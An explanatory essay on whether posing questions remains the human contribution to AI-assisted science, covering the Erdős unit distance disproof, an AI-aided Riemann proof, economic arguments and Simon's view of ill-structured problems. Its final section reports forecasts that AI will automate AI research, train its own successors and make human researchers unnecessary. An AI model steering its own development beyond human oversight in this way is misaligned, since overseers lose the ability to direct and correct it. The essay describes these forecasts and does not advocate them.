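# Posing questions as the human role in science done with AI

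## What it takes to pose a scientific question, and how cheap answers have become

Posing a scientific question means noticing something that nobody yet knows, stating it precisely enough to tell what would answer it, and judging that it deserves the effort. For most of the history of science, the people who posed the questions also answered them or passed them on to students and colleagues. AI systems now do much of the answering. Most of these are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and that by 2026 also write code, search the literature and work for hours without help. In *Quo Vadis?*, a survey of AI in scientific discovery, Jedlička (2026) writes that the scientist's role can shrink to defining the objective, prompting the system and supervising it.

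Many scientists conclude that people's continuing contribution to science will be good questions. This claim is hard to assess as stated, because "asking" covers several tasks, and a machine may do one well and another badly.

### Four acts

Suppose a hospital doctor notices that patients on a certain blood-pressure drug seem to catch fewer chest infections than other patients. This is *problem finding*, which means noticing or inventing a question that nobody has asked you to answer. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, lists the usual starting points: an anomaly, a practical aim, a gap in the literature, a contradiction between models, or a new instrument.

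The doctor's puzzle is still vague. *Question formulation* turns it into a question such as "Among adults over sixty, does the drug reduce the number of chest infections in one winter, compared with a placebo?" Now she can say what would count as an answer, but the question leaves out some things, including younger patients and the reason for the effect.

*Problem selection* is deciding which of the available questions should get money and time. *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (2026) calls this stage "pursuit" and places it between generating ideas and accepting results. The paper observes that most discussion of AI in science concerns generation and acceptance, although AI may change pursuit the most. Scientists choose by criteria they often cannot put into words, such as whether an idea is interesting or minimally plausible. *Research taste* is the ability to choose well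 before the result is known.

The remaining act is to split the question into tasks: settle the dose, define a chest infection, recruit the patients, and decide which assumption to test first because everything else depends on it. King expects a capable AI system to do the same with a broad hypothesis. Real projects seldom go through the four acts in order, and people often reformulate the question after a task fails.

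A question is easy to confuse with a hypothesis, a goal or a prompt. "Does the drug prevent chest infections?" is a question. "The drug prevents them by reducing fluid in the lungs" is a hypothesis, in King's terms a proposed extension or revision of scientific knowledge. "Fewer old people should die of pneumonia" is a goal, which doesn't specify what anyone needs to find out. King describes working backwards from such a goal to the uncertainties that stand in its way.

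A prompt is the text that a person gives to an AI system, and it need not contain a question. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an experiment with AI research agents, systems that carry out many research steps by themselves towards an assigned goal. Their instructions ran to about 7,300 words but named no field or topic. A separate procedure of about 2,400 words had the agents test each candidate question, for instance by asking whether somebody had already applied an existing method to the same problem, whether the result would follow from the definitions, and which decision would change for each possible answer. The agents therefore had to come up with the question, while people supplied the standards for a good one. A person and a machine can share credit for a question to any degree, and researchers have proposed a scale for grading it.

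### What makes a question useful

Writing a question is easy, but King gives six conditions that a useful scientific question should meet. The quickest way to understand each condition is to look at a question that fails it.

| Condition | A question that fails it | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has resolved it yet | Are there infinitely many prime numbers? | Euclid proved more than two thousand years ago that there are. |
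| Observation, experiment or proof could answer it in principle | Does a particle exist that interacts with nothing at all? | No instrument could ever register one. |
| It connects to a coherent body of knowledge | Do wounds heal faster in people born under the sign of Aries? | A clinic could count cases, but nothing known about healing would help anyone interpret the count. |
| The answer has consequences for other beliefs or for applications | Is the number of rice grains in this sack odd or even? | Nobody would think or act differently either way. |
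| It is specific enough to guide an investigation | How does the brain work? | A researcher could start anywhere and would not know when to stop. |
| It is important enough to justify the cost | Does this remedy shorten a cold by ten minutes? | Detecting so small an effect would take a huge trial. |

Unlike the others, the last condition requires somebody to weigh one human need against another. King grants that a machine can estimate how much an answer would reduce scientific uncertainty or lead to further experiments, but he denies that it can decide by itself which human needs come first. That denial reads more as a rule about who should have authority than as a finding about what machines can do.

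Mathematicians would probably add fruitfulness to the list. A *fruitful problem* is one whose solution is likely to yield methods or questions that are useful elsewhere. According to Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026), solving a well-chosen problem yields, with luck, a general insight or technique instead of a narrow trick. Nobody can verify in advance that a problem is fruitful. *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) explains that one can check an answer against the truth, but the value of a question becomes clear only later, from what other researchers do with it.

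### Well-structured and ill-structured problems

In a *well-structured problem*, the goal, the permitted steps and the test of success are all fixed before the work starts. Examples are a chess puzzle and the task of predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, at which AI systems excel. King points out that people give such a prediction system the problem, the form of the inputs and outputs, the training data and the measure of success. In an *ill-structured problem*, at least one of the goal, the permitted steps and the test of success is still open. "Why do we age?" is ill-structured because biologists do not agree on what an explanation of ageing would have to explain.

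How well-structured a problem is has little to do with how hard it is. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, was well-structured throughout the 167 years it went unproved. OpenAI (2026) calls mathematics a particularly clear test of machine reasoning because the problems are precise and people can check the proofs.

Much of posing a question is turning an ill-structured problem into a well-structured one, which can leave out part of the original problem. A biologist who cannot say why we age may instead ask which genes lengthen a worm's life. A correct answer to that question may still not explain why we age.

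### One problem through all four acts

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how often the same distance can occur among *n* points in the plane. Eighty years later an OpenAI model disproved his conjecture about the answer. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) describes the history and the solution in enough detail to show fairly precisely who did what.

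Erdős found the problem of how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Let u(*n*) be the largest possible number. Points in a row, spaced 1 apart, give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*. Erdős got more pairs by choosing a distance that occurs in many directions in the grid. For example, 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a step of 1 across and 8 up has the same length as a step of 4 across and 7 up. When the grid is scaled so that the chosen distance is 1, the number of pairs grows like *n*^(1 + c/log log *n*) for some constant c. Because c/log log *n* approaches zero as *n* grows, this is only slightly faster than *n*.

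Erdős showed that u(*n*) is at most of the order of *n*^(3/2), since two circles of radius 1 cross in at most two points. Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter lowered the exponent to 4/3 in 1984. Erdős conjectured that the true exponent tends to 1 as *n* grows. The problem is very well structured, because it is clear what would refute the conjecture. One would need a fixed number δ above zero, and infinitely many values of *n* for which some arrangement has at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs.

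Erdős also did a lot of the selecting. He returned to the problem repeatedly, offered $300 for a proof or disproof in 1982, and later raised the prize to $500. Alon believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry thought about it at some point. OpenAI was much less selective. It ran a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems that included this one. Daniel Litt, another contributor to the *Remarks*, says that a mathematician picks a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply, while the best autonomous AI mathematics so far has come from going through whole lists of problems.

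The model did the splitting. The mathematician Timothy Gowers reconstructs it as a series of hints that would have led an expert to the solution. The first hint is to look for a counterexample. The next step is to return to Erdős's grid and treat its points as numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1, because mathematicians know richer number systems that behave similarly. A further hint is to use a sequence of such systems, each more complicated than the last, while keeping some of their ingredients bounded. Alon and colleagues wrote up a version of the argument that rests on two lemmas. One turns any suitable high-dimensional lattice into a set of points in the plane with many unit distances, and the other shows that the number systems supply such lattices. The model's proof gave no explicit δ, but Will Sawin has since shown that δ can be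 0.014.

Nobody had followed these hints, though none is very long, partly because most people believed Erdős and tried to prove him right. Gowers writes that it never occurred to him to attempt a disproof. Jacob Tsimerman did attempt one and thought of letting the number systems grow, but he found the idea daunting and made no progress. Sawin adds a technical reason. Switching to any single richer number system and keeping it fixed gives exactly Erdős's old bound, so there is no sign that changing systems will help. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that if anyone had seen a reason to assemble a group with the right expertise, they would have found the counterexample in about the time they spent studying the machine's.

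If Wood is right, the scarce thing was the decision to look in an unpopular direction, and that decision is part of asking a question. The usual summary of the case, that a person posed the question and a machine answered it, is true of Erdős's question but omits the smaller questions within it, several of which the model posed to itself.

Thomas Bloom gives a "moderated yes" to the question of whether the result has taught mathematicians something new about the problem. Number theory is evidently more useful to discrete geometry than people suspected, but the disproof did not produce the new geometric tools that a proof would probably have needed.

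### How far machines had taken over answering by December 2026

The unit distance result dates from May 2026, and within six months it no longer looked exceptional.

Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, in an eight-page memoir on how many primes lie below a given bound. The irregularities in that count depend on where the zeta function equals zero. Riemann thought it very likely that all the relevant zeros lie on one line, but said he had not pursued a proof because his immediate purpose did not require it. An August 2026 paper recounts this episode. It lists Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, as its author and credits a person, Jarred Sumner, with posing the problem it addresses. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that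 lets a computer check every step of an argument.

A day later Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that all 175,187 files had passed his checks, including one by a second, independently written program. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, notes that no human has read the whole proof, and that Alpöge estimates a readable version would exceed 250,000 pages. She writes that in such work "the human mathematician frames the question and steers".

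People also had to make sure that the formal statement meant what Riemann meant. A checking program can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but if the experts had got that statement wrong, the program would have certified the answer to a different question. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts in Lean and in number theory had carefully vetted the statement, and two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

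OpenAI's release of October 2026 gives a better indication of how much computation an answer takes. The company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so there was roughly one group of results for every eleven problems. Most results took on average about three hours of computation at the level of OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro service, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Because each result takes so little computation, a failure rate that would end a human career is quite tolerable.

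However, companies choose what they announce. The mathematician Terence Tao warns in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026) that most evidence about AI in mathematics comes from uncontrolled conditions, and that successes get publicity while failures do not. He cites the First Proof project as an exception. Working mathematicians contribute ten research-level problems to each batch. They already know the solutions but have never posted them online, so a model cannot have seen them. In the second batch, which used models available to the public in late May 2026, expert referees passed at least one solution to seven of the ten problems, meaning that the solution was essentially flawless or needed only minor revision. The computation cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. The figure of seven combines the best results of four AI systems, so it may overstate what any single system can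 do. On the other hand, the models are now half a year old. Tao expects mathematics to move from proof scarcity to "proof abundance".

Riemann, OpenAI's staff and the First Proof contributors supplied the questions in these cases. Because all three efforts set out to answer questions that people already had, they are strong evidence about how well machines can answer questions but almost no evidence about whether machines can find problems themselves.

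### Proof and experiment

The examples come from mathematics for a reason. In *How to be a scientist in the age of AI*, Mol (2026) observes that models appear most capable in fields where even the hardest questions have clear, verifiably correct answers. He attributes this to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a training method in which the model attempts very many problems and gets a reward when an automatic check finds its answer correct. The method is of little use where no such check exists.

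A laboratory scientist cannot get an answer by checking alone. A machine can prove that a conclusion follows from a mathematical model of a cell, but, as King stresses, only experiments can show whether real cells behave like the model. Machines can do some of the experimenting. King's robot Adam, built in the 2000s, formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments to decide between them, carried these out and used the results to revise its estimates. Its successor Eve screened compounds for new drugs. But using a robot does not make yeast grow faster, and the doctor's trial of the blood-pressure drug would still take a winter.

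This changes how much each of the four acts matters. Choosing a problem gets harder when ideas are quick to generate but slow to test. OpenAI could be careless about problem selection because a wrong choice wasted a few hours of computing. A laboratory with 4,000 candidate hypotheses has to pick a handful, and a bad pick may waste a year. *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* quotes an older remark that verification is "so very costly in time, energy, and money", and this is still largely true outside mathematics.

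### Three views

One view is that as answers become easier to get, posing questions becomes the step that limits scientific output, and so the scarce thing that people contribute. OpenAI took this view in May, writing that "people choose the problems that matter". Another view is that machines will soon pose the questions as well, as Gowers guesses in a footnote to his comments in Alon and colleagues. A third is that people learn to ask by answering, so those who leave the answering to machines will lose the skill of asking or never acquire it.

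## The view that questions become the scarce human contribution

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made this argument in 2017, before today's AI systems, in *With AI, Answers Are Cheap, But Questions Are The Future*. He predicted that machines would soon explain anything already known, for free. For thousands of years it had been easier to ask a question than to answer it. Kelly expected this to reverse, because people absorb an answer quickly but need time to come up with a good question. He claimed only that asking would be the human role "at least for a while".

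He had said much the same about Google in a 2014 conversation. *Science is expanding our ignorance, not answers*, a page from a 2025 workshop on language models, reprints that conversation with "AI" in place of "Google" throughout. The conversation still makes sense because its argument requires only that answers are easy to get, whatever the source.

Some eminent scientists now make this argument from their own experience. Michael Levitt, who shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, has six AI agents that write his code and summarise texts for him. In October 2026 he told a conference that AI has the answers and people need to pose the questions (吴, 2026, *人工智能拥有答案，而人类需要提出好问题*). He said a good question is already worth more than the ability to carry out the research, and the best scientists will be those who ask the best questions. Two weeks later, he told a forum in Shanghai that asking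 good questions is now the scarce skill because scientists can test in an afternoon an idea that might once have taken a year (张, 2026, *科研范式因时而变，“为何出发”始终不变*).

Terence Tao seems to hold a similar view about mathematics. According to *Terence Tao* (Nicholson, 2026), a post on OpenAI's forum, he told a conference in March 2026 that as AI makes routine problem-solving easier, mathematicians will most need to be good at picking problems, organising the work and verifying the results. This is Nicholson's paraphrase, and only the first of these skills concerns questions. Tao also said that AI lets him try "crazier things" because he can quickly find out whether an idea fails at the first step.

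*As Answers Get Cheaper, Questions Grow Dearer* (Choudary and Van Alstyne, 2025), an essay in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, extends the case beyond science. Once cameras could produce accurate likenesses cheaply, painters no longer had to compete on accuracy, and the Impressionists began asking what else a painting could do. In the 1940s, engineers at Bell Labs were trying to reduce noise on telephone lines when Claude Shannon asked what information was passing through them, a question that led to information theory.

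Choudary and Van Alstyne add that language models give plausible answers, and people tend to stop asking once an answer feels good enough. Easy answers would then make good questions both more valuable and rarer. They cite one study in which AI raised the productivity of call-centre workers by 14% on average, and a field experiment in Kenya to support the claim that AI advice might cut an inexperienced entrepreneur's profits by 10%. These results suggest that some users need judgement to benefit from an answer, but neither study measured the quality of anyone's questions. The historical examples are even weaker evidence, since they include only questions that turned out well and omit the engineers' odd questions that led nowhere and were forgotten.

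The historian Dan Cohen (2025), in *Asking Good Questions Is Harder Than Giving Great Answers*, points out that the usual tests of AI do not measure the ability to ask questions. He took the history section of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 3,000 extremely hard questions for AI systems, and got one of sixteen answers right. Cohen has a doctorate in history, and he thinks that work at that level is more about asking uncommon questions. His example is a book that began with the question of why concert audiences, once rowdy, fell silent. A high score on the exam would not show whether an AI system could have thought of that question.

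### The economics of complements

The economic reasoning behind the view comes from *Prediction Machines* (2018), by the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb. They treat AI as a fall in the price of prediction, by which they mean using information you have to produce information you don't have. When something gets cheaper, people use more of it and also want more of its *complements*, the goods that go with it. Cheaper coffee raises the demand for sugar and lowers the demand for tea, which is a substitute.

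Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb describe judgement, which means working out how much each possible outcome matters to you, as the complement of prediction. Suppose a forecast gives a 30% chance of rain. Whether you should take an umbrella also depends on how much you dislike getting wet and how much you dislike carrying one. If forecasts were rare and expensive, you would probably go by habit. With a free forecast every hour, you have many more decisions to make, and each requires judgement.

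On this view, just as people still have to judge how to use an AI's forecasts, scientists still have to choose which problems it should answer. A mathematician who can solve three problems in a decade would have to choose a new one every day if AI gave her an answer every afternoon.

More demand for judgement does not make it scarce if the supply also grows, and the economics does not require that judgement to come from a person. For example, a machine that has seen someone leave their umbrella at home forty times can predict what they will do on the next grey morning.

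Choosing may not even become more valuable. Levitt compares research to ants looking for food. Perhaps one attempt in a hundred succeeds, and AI makes each attempt faster and easier. But ants find food by trying many paths, not by choosing well. Tao's "crazier things" are likewise ideas that were previously impractical for him to try. If attempts become easy enough, a scientist can get by with less judgement than before.

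### An illustrative calculation

Some invented numbers help to show which effect is larger. Suppose that solving a question takes 10 units of effort, checking the solution takes 1, and a research group has 110 units available, enough to try ten questions. One candidate question in ten is valuable, but nobody knows which until the group has done the work. Someone who chooses at random will find one valuable question on average, while a skilled chooser, half of whose picks are valuable, will find five.

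If the cost of solving falls to 0.1, each attempt costs 1.1, and the same budget pays for 100 attempts. If only 100 candidate questions exist, the group can try them all and will find the 10 valuable ones no matter who chooses. If 1,000 exist, the random chooser finds 10 valuable questions and the skilled one finds 50.

| Cost of solving | Candidate questions | Questions tried | Random chooser finds | Skilled chooser finds | Skill adds |
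|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 or 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 50 | 40 |

The same fall in cost makes skill at choosing questions ten times as valuable with the large pool and worthless with the small one. The value of choosing therefore depends on whether there are more candidate questions than the group can solve and check.

Parts of mathematics seem to have a small enough pool of problems that AI can try them all. OpenAI, for example, ran its model on about 4,000 problems. The University of Michigan's *The Scientific Challenge Atlas*, a proposal for a public list of questions that AI could answer from existing data, mentions a project that resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars per problem. At that price, there is little need to deliberate over which problem to attempt first. Tao has warned that good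 problems are running out.

Chemistry looks more like the large pool. Omar Yaghi, who won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2025, designs porous crystals from molecular parts that fit together in an astronomical number of ways. AI can easily propose tens of thousands of candidate materials, far more than anyone can make. 张 reports that Yaghi therefore wants a "science of choice", which would study how to choose among candidates instead of leaving the choice to experience and intuition.

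Kelly would expect the pool of questions to be large everywhere. He once hired a researcher to find out what life would be like if he could get an instant answer to every question, and he writes on his blog, The Technium, that each answer immediately raised three to five new questions. This is one person's experience, and he did not count how many of the new questions were worth answering.

In the same calculation, making solutions even cheaper soon stops helping. If solving became free, the cost of checking would still limit the group to 110 attempts, only ten more than before. In experimental science this limit comes sooner. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) points out that each test in biomedicine is slow, costly and only partly informative. Suppose checking costs 10 and solving costs 1, so the group can try ten questions. If the cost of solving falls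 to 0.1, it can still try only ten, with a little money left over. Skill in choosing questions adds 4 both before and after the change, so it matters a great deal in such a laboratory, but no more than it did before answers became cheap.

So far, the skilled chooser's work has used none of the budget. Now suppose that reading each candidate takes 0.1 and that she reads ten for every one she tries. With solving at 0.1 and checking at 1, each attempt takes 2.1, so the budget allows 52 attempts and she finds 26 valuable questions. She still does much better than the random chooser, but her skill adds 16 valuable questions instead of 40. Reading now takes nearly half of her budget, so she has good reason to hand it to a machine.

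Real data on whether people who are good at choosing ideas benefit most when ideas are easy to generate would be far more useful than these numbers. One paper often cited as proof that judgement gains value is not evidence for that or any other claim. Aidan Toner-Rodgers of MIT posted it in November 2024, and it reported that an AI tool in a materials laboratory helped the best scientists most because they could tell which of its suggestions to pursue. In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025), which refers to the study, now carries an editor's note quoting MIT's statement.

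### Whether the bottleneck lies elsewhere

A *bottleneck* is the step that limits the output of a process, so speeding up the other steps gains little. Levitt and Kelly in effect place the bottleneck at the start of research, where people pose questions, but there are good reasons to look for it near the end.

Tao starts with an obvious goal, to solve as many open mathematical problems as possible, and revises it whenever he finds a way of meeting it that would not help mathematics. Many purported solutions are wrong, so somebody has to verify them. A verified proof may be one that nobody understands, so somebody has to explain it. Other mathematicians must then digest and accept the result. Finally, the important results have to enter textbooks in their most natural form, with the right proof instead of the first one. Tao calls this last stage canonicalisation and considers it the slowest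 and most valuable of the five.

AI has greatly accelerated the generation and verification of proofs. Tao expects this to cause "proof indigestion", with proofs piling up faster than people can verify them, verified proofs faster than people can write them up readably, and published proofs faster than mathematicians can absorb them. The Erdős problems database already holds dozens of AI-generated submissions, many of which no expert has volunteered to vouch for. Tao wants his profession to give less credit for being first to solve a problem and more for exposition, refereeing and other work that helps mathematicians digest proofs.

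Tao's five stages start from open problems and do not include posing them. If he has the process right, mathematics will run short of people who explain and referee before it runs short of people who ask questions. But he analyses only problem-solving, and says that theory-building matters at least as much and needs its own analysis. His stages leave out posing questions partly because he chose to start with problem-solving.

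For the rest of science, the most direct evidence comes from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech that included a survey of 637 American and British scientists. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Codreanu, reports that about 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years. Nearly a quarter named physical experiments or data collection as the constraint, and the share was closer to a third in the physical sciences and engineering. The interview also reports that 88% of the scientists spent more than a tenth of the time AI saved them verifying its output.

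These are scientists' impressions of their own work, and a third of them reported neither a longer nor a shorter backlog. The survey also did not examine how good the waiting hypotheses were, and Codreanu's comment to Gamble that many of them seem worth considering is a guess. Still, the result fits what people who build research agents expect. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) states that the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

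Defenders of the view can reasonably reply that a bottleneck in checking is a reason to choose questions better, because the longer the backlog grows, the more it matters what is checked first. Gamble similarly says that a larger number of plausible ideas creates a selection problem for a laboratory that can run only a few experiments. In the calculation, a group that can make ten attempts and chooses at random finds one valuable question. Doubling its capacity would raise this to two, while learning to choose well would raise it to five.

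The strength of this reply depends on how far anyone can beat chance. If the skilled chooser were right one time in six instead of one time in two, the group would do better to double its capacity. Tests of research taste are meant to measure this advantage over chance, in machines as well as in people.

The reply also supports a narrower claim than the original. It shows that selecting problems becomes more valuable when hypotheses pile up, but not that finding them does. A laboratory with two hundred untested hypotheses has little use for another unless it is much better than the rest. In mathematics, the selection may not even be among questions, since a mathematician with hundreds of unread proofs has to decide which answers deserve her attention.

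### Ability and entitlement

Even if choosing questions does become more valuable, that alone doesn't show that people should do it. Two claims are often merged here. One is that people ask better questions than machines do. The other is that people have the right to decide what science is for, however well machines ask.

King makes the ability claim when he writes that human scientists remain better at identifying questions that are important "rather than merely tractable". This factual claim could stop being true, as Kelly's "at least for a while" allows. Some scientists already use AI to help choose questions. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. When exploring research directions, these scientists often asked the AI to propose what to investigate. When developing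 a specific question, they usually brought their own and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. They were therefore delegating some of the problem finding and keeping more of the formulation, whereas Levitt's slogan suggests a different division. However, asking for a suggestion is different from following it, and all of these scientists had signed up for a ChatGPT plan.

Yaghi's laboratory also lets AI do much of the choosing. According to 张, a language model proposed 96 sets of crystallisation conditions for potential new materials, robots tested them, and the model used the results to make its next proposals. Within a month the materials crystallised markedly better, an improvement that would often have taken years by trial and error. Yaghi decided which materials to pursue and why, but his "science of choice" is largely a plan for making choices with AI. Codreanu is similarly optimistic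 that AI can score hypotheses for feasibility, novelty and expected value. He adds that the hard part is deciding how to weigh these against each other, since the easiest hypothesis to test may also be the least interesting.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher gave the entitlement claim its best-known form in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). There are endlessly many truths, and most are not worth knowing. Their significance depends partly on what people care about, so scientists cannot set their agenda from nature alone. Kitcher imagines representatives of every perspective in a society who learn what the sciences could achieve and what the others need, and then deliberate about which questions to pursue. Science is "well-ordered" if its agenda matches the one they would choose. He does not propose a popular vote, because voters may know little about what is possible or about one another's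 needs.

On Kitcher's account, even if a machine could predict perfectly how many years of life the answer to each open question in medicine would save, people would still have to decide whether a year at eighty counts as much as a year at eight, and how much to spend on medicine instead of astronomy. Better predictions would inform those decisions without settling them. As in the umbrella example, someone has to judge how good or bad each outcome would be, but here the people deciding disagree about that.

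Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) use a similar division of labour in *From AI for Science to Agentic Science*, a survey of autonomous research systems. In their formal description, the scientist supplies a set of goals and the agent pursues subgoals that advance them. That is a sensible rule for designing an agent, but it doesn't show that people choose goals well.

King worries, more practically, that AI scientists could concentrate scientific power, and he concludes that their development must include accountability and governance. A company that owns thousands of machine researchers can set much of a field's agenda, whether its staff or its software picks the questions. Human control over that choice would not reassure Kitcher if the humans were a few employees of one firm.

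The entitlement claim will therefore hold however much machines improve, but it gives scientists a smaller role than they might hope. The right to say what science is for belongs to the public, and a patient has as good a claim to it as an immunologist. That right also covers only the broad aims. Nobody has a democratic stake in which number system a proof should use, so the many small questions inside a project can be left to whichever people or machines ask them best. The forecast that working scientists will spend their days posing questions depends on the ability claim, and holds only as long as people are better at it than machines.

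## The view that machines will pose the questions too

In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973), Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, argued that people make a vague problem precise by the same means they use to solve a precise one. If he was right, a machine that is good at answering questions already has most of what it needs to pose them, which is a reason to doubt that people will stay better at posing them.

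### Simon's argument

Simon pointed out that a fixed test of success is of little use unless the solver can apply it with a practical amount of computing. Even the usual examples of well-structured problems fail by that standard. The rules of chess define a best move, but no player can search far enough ahead to be sure of finding it, so players roughly estimate how good each position is and reconsider when the opponent does something unexpected. Winning a game is therefore not a well-structured problem, though choosing a single move may be. Simon concluded that problems are generally ill-structured at first, and that people give them structure while preparing to solve them.

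Simon's main example is an architect designing a house. The client gives a budget and the size of the family. There is no agreed test for the right house, and nobody could list every possible design. But the architect remembers that a house needs a structure and that the structure needs heating. The heating must keep the rooms at 70 degrees when it is five below zero outside, and an engineer can calculate what that takes. Simon explained this process with two alternating mechanisms, neither of which is specific to posing questions. One solves the small, clear problem at hand. The other detects features of the work so far and retrieves new goals, constraints and options from memory, which changes the problem.

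Some of Simon's contemporaries objected that the real thinking is in structuring a problem and that the rest is routine. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell replied that, if so, a person given several tasks of the same kind would find only the first one a problem. Simon acknowledged, however, that much of the effort goes into structuring.

He thought the programs of 1973 mainly lacked a very large memory of possibly relevant information. Language models have something close to that. The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture also fits his description fairly well, since the route Gowers reconstructed goes from Erdős's grid to similar number systems.

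However, Simon's architect has a client, and his other examples, a composer writing a fugue and a navy designing a battleship, also begin after somebody has decided what to make. His argument therefore covers question formulation much better than problem finding. His later work on computer discovery went a little further. BACON, a program he developed with Pat Langley and others, found Kepler's third law in a table of the planets' distances and periods, but people had chosen the table. KEKADA, which he built with Deepak Kulkarni in the 1980s, modelled the biochemist Hans Krebs's discovery of how the body makes urea. When an experiment gave a surprising result, KEKADA made the surprise its next problem, which is a simple form of problem finding. Gigerenzer and Goldstein's *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* quotes Simon's 1992 claim that programs made scientific discoveries in "humanoid ways".

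One can extend the argument by treating "find something worth investigating" as another ill-structured problem. A machine would search through anomalies, gaps and contradictions until a candidate passed some test of worth. It is easy to imagine the search but not the test, because a question's value becomes clear only later.

### Where a machine could get the test

A machine could learn the test from the scientific literature, which records what people asked and what came of it. For example, a developer could train a system on the questions researchers asked in 1995 and what others had done with them by 2005, across more fields than any person could follow. Scientists seldom publish the questions they gave up on, which leaves a large gap in the record. Companies that run research agents could fill part of that gap from their own logs, which include the failures.

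A machine could also manage without much foresight by trying many questions and keeping the good ones. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built agents that proposed ideas, ran experiments and tried again. The agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong AI model using only a weaker model's supervision. But people had chosen that problem, and it came with a measure of success, which the agents needed to tell which results to keep.

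A different argument is that people have often been wrong about what machines could never do in research. In 1973 Simon described the best chess programs as modest and wrote that theorem provers usually failed on difficult theorems. He noted that some people said the provers would need "ingenuity" to succeed. Chess programs have long since beaten the world champion, and in November 2026 Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo writes in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) that the past decade has been "one vaunted limitation after another being overcome".

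This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who says that machines will never ask good questions, but it is little help in predicting when they will. In 1958 Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took nearly forty.

### What the laboratories intend and what forecasters expect

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system gets its questions from people, and people at OpenAI still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

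OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, and high-level planning was still a minimal share in August. This is weak evidence that people were doing the planning, because a decision may take only one sentence even when the code to carry it out runs to ten thousand lines.

The company published new figures in November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), in October agents completed an estimated 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Some of the improvement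 may come from researchers learning what to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed. Because a researcher had to define each task before delegating it, the figures measure how well agents answer questions, not whether they can pose them.

The company's interviews with its researchers offer more evidence on who poses the questions. The researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". According to The Rundown AI, they credited people with the ideas they discussed that went into GPT-6 Astra, a model from earlier in the autumn. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped to generate key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last. Two models are too few to show a trend, and "helped" could mean a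 lot or a little. But the researchers work with the agents every day and have some reason to overrate themselves, so the credit they give Codex carries some weight.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects all AI research to become automated. He wrote in *Automating AI Research* (Import AI, May 2026) that a model might train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two, at least as a proof of concept.

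The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes the choice of experiments central to its model of AI progress. In the first stage of the model, AI takes over coding, so a company can set up experiments faster. The computing power to run them becomes the bottleneck, and faster coding helps less and less. In the second stage, progress depends increasingly on research taste, meaning skill at setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Better taste gets more out of each experiment. The stage ends with a "superhuman AI researcher", which matches the best human researcher's taste and makes the human staff unnecessary. After that, AI improves AI, and the process speeds up if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

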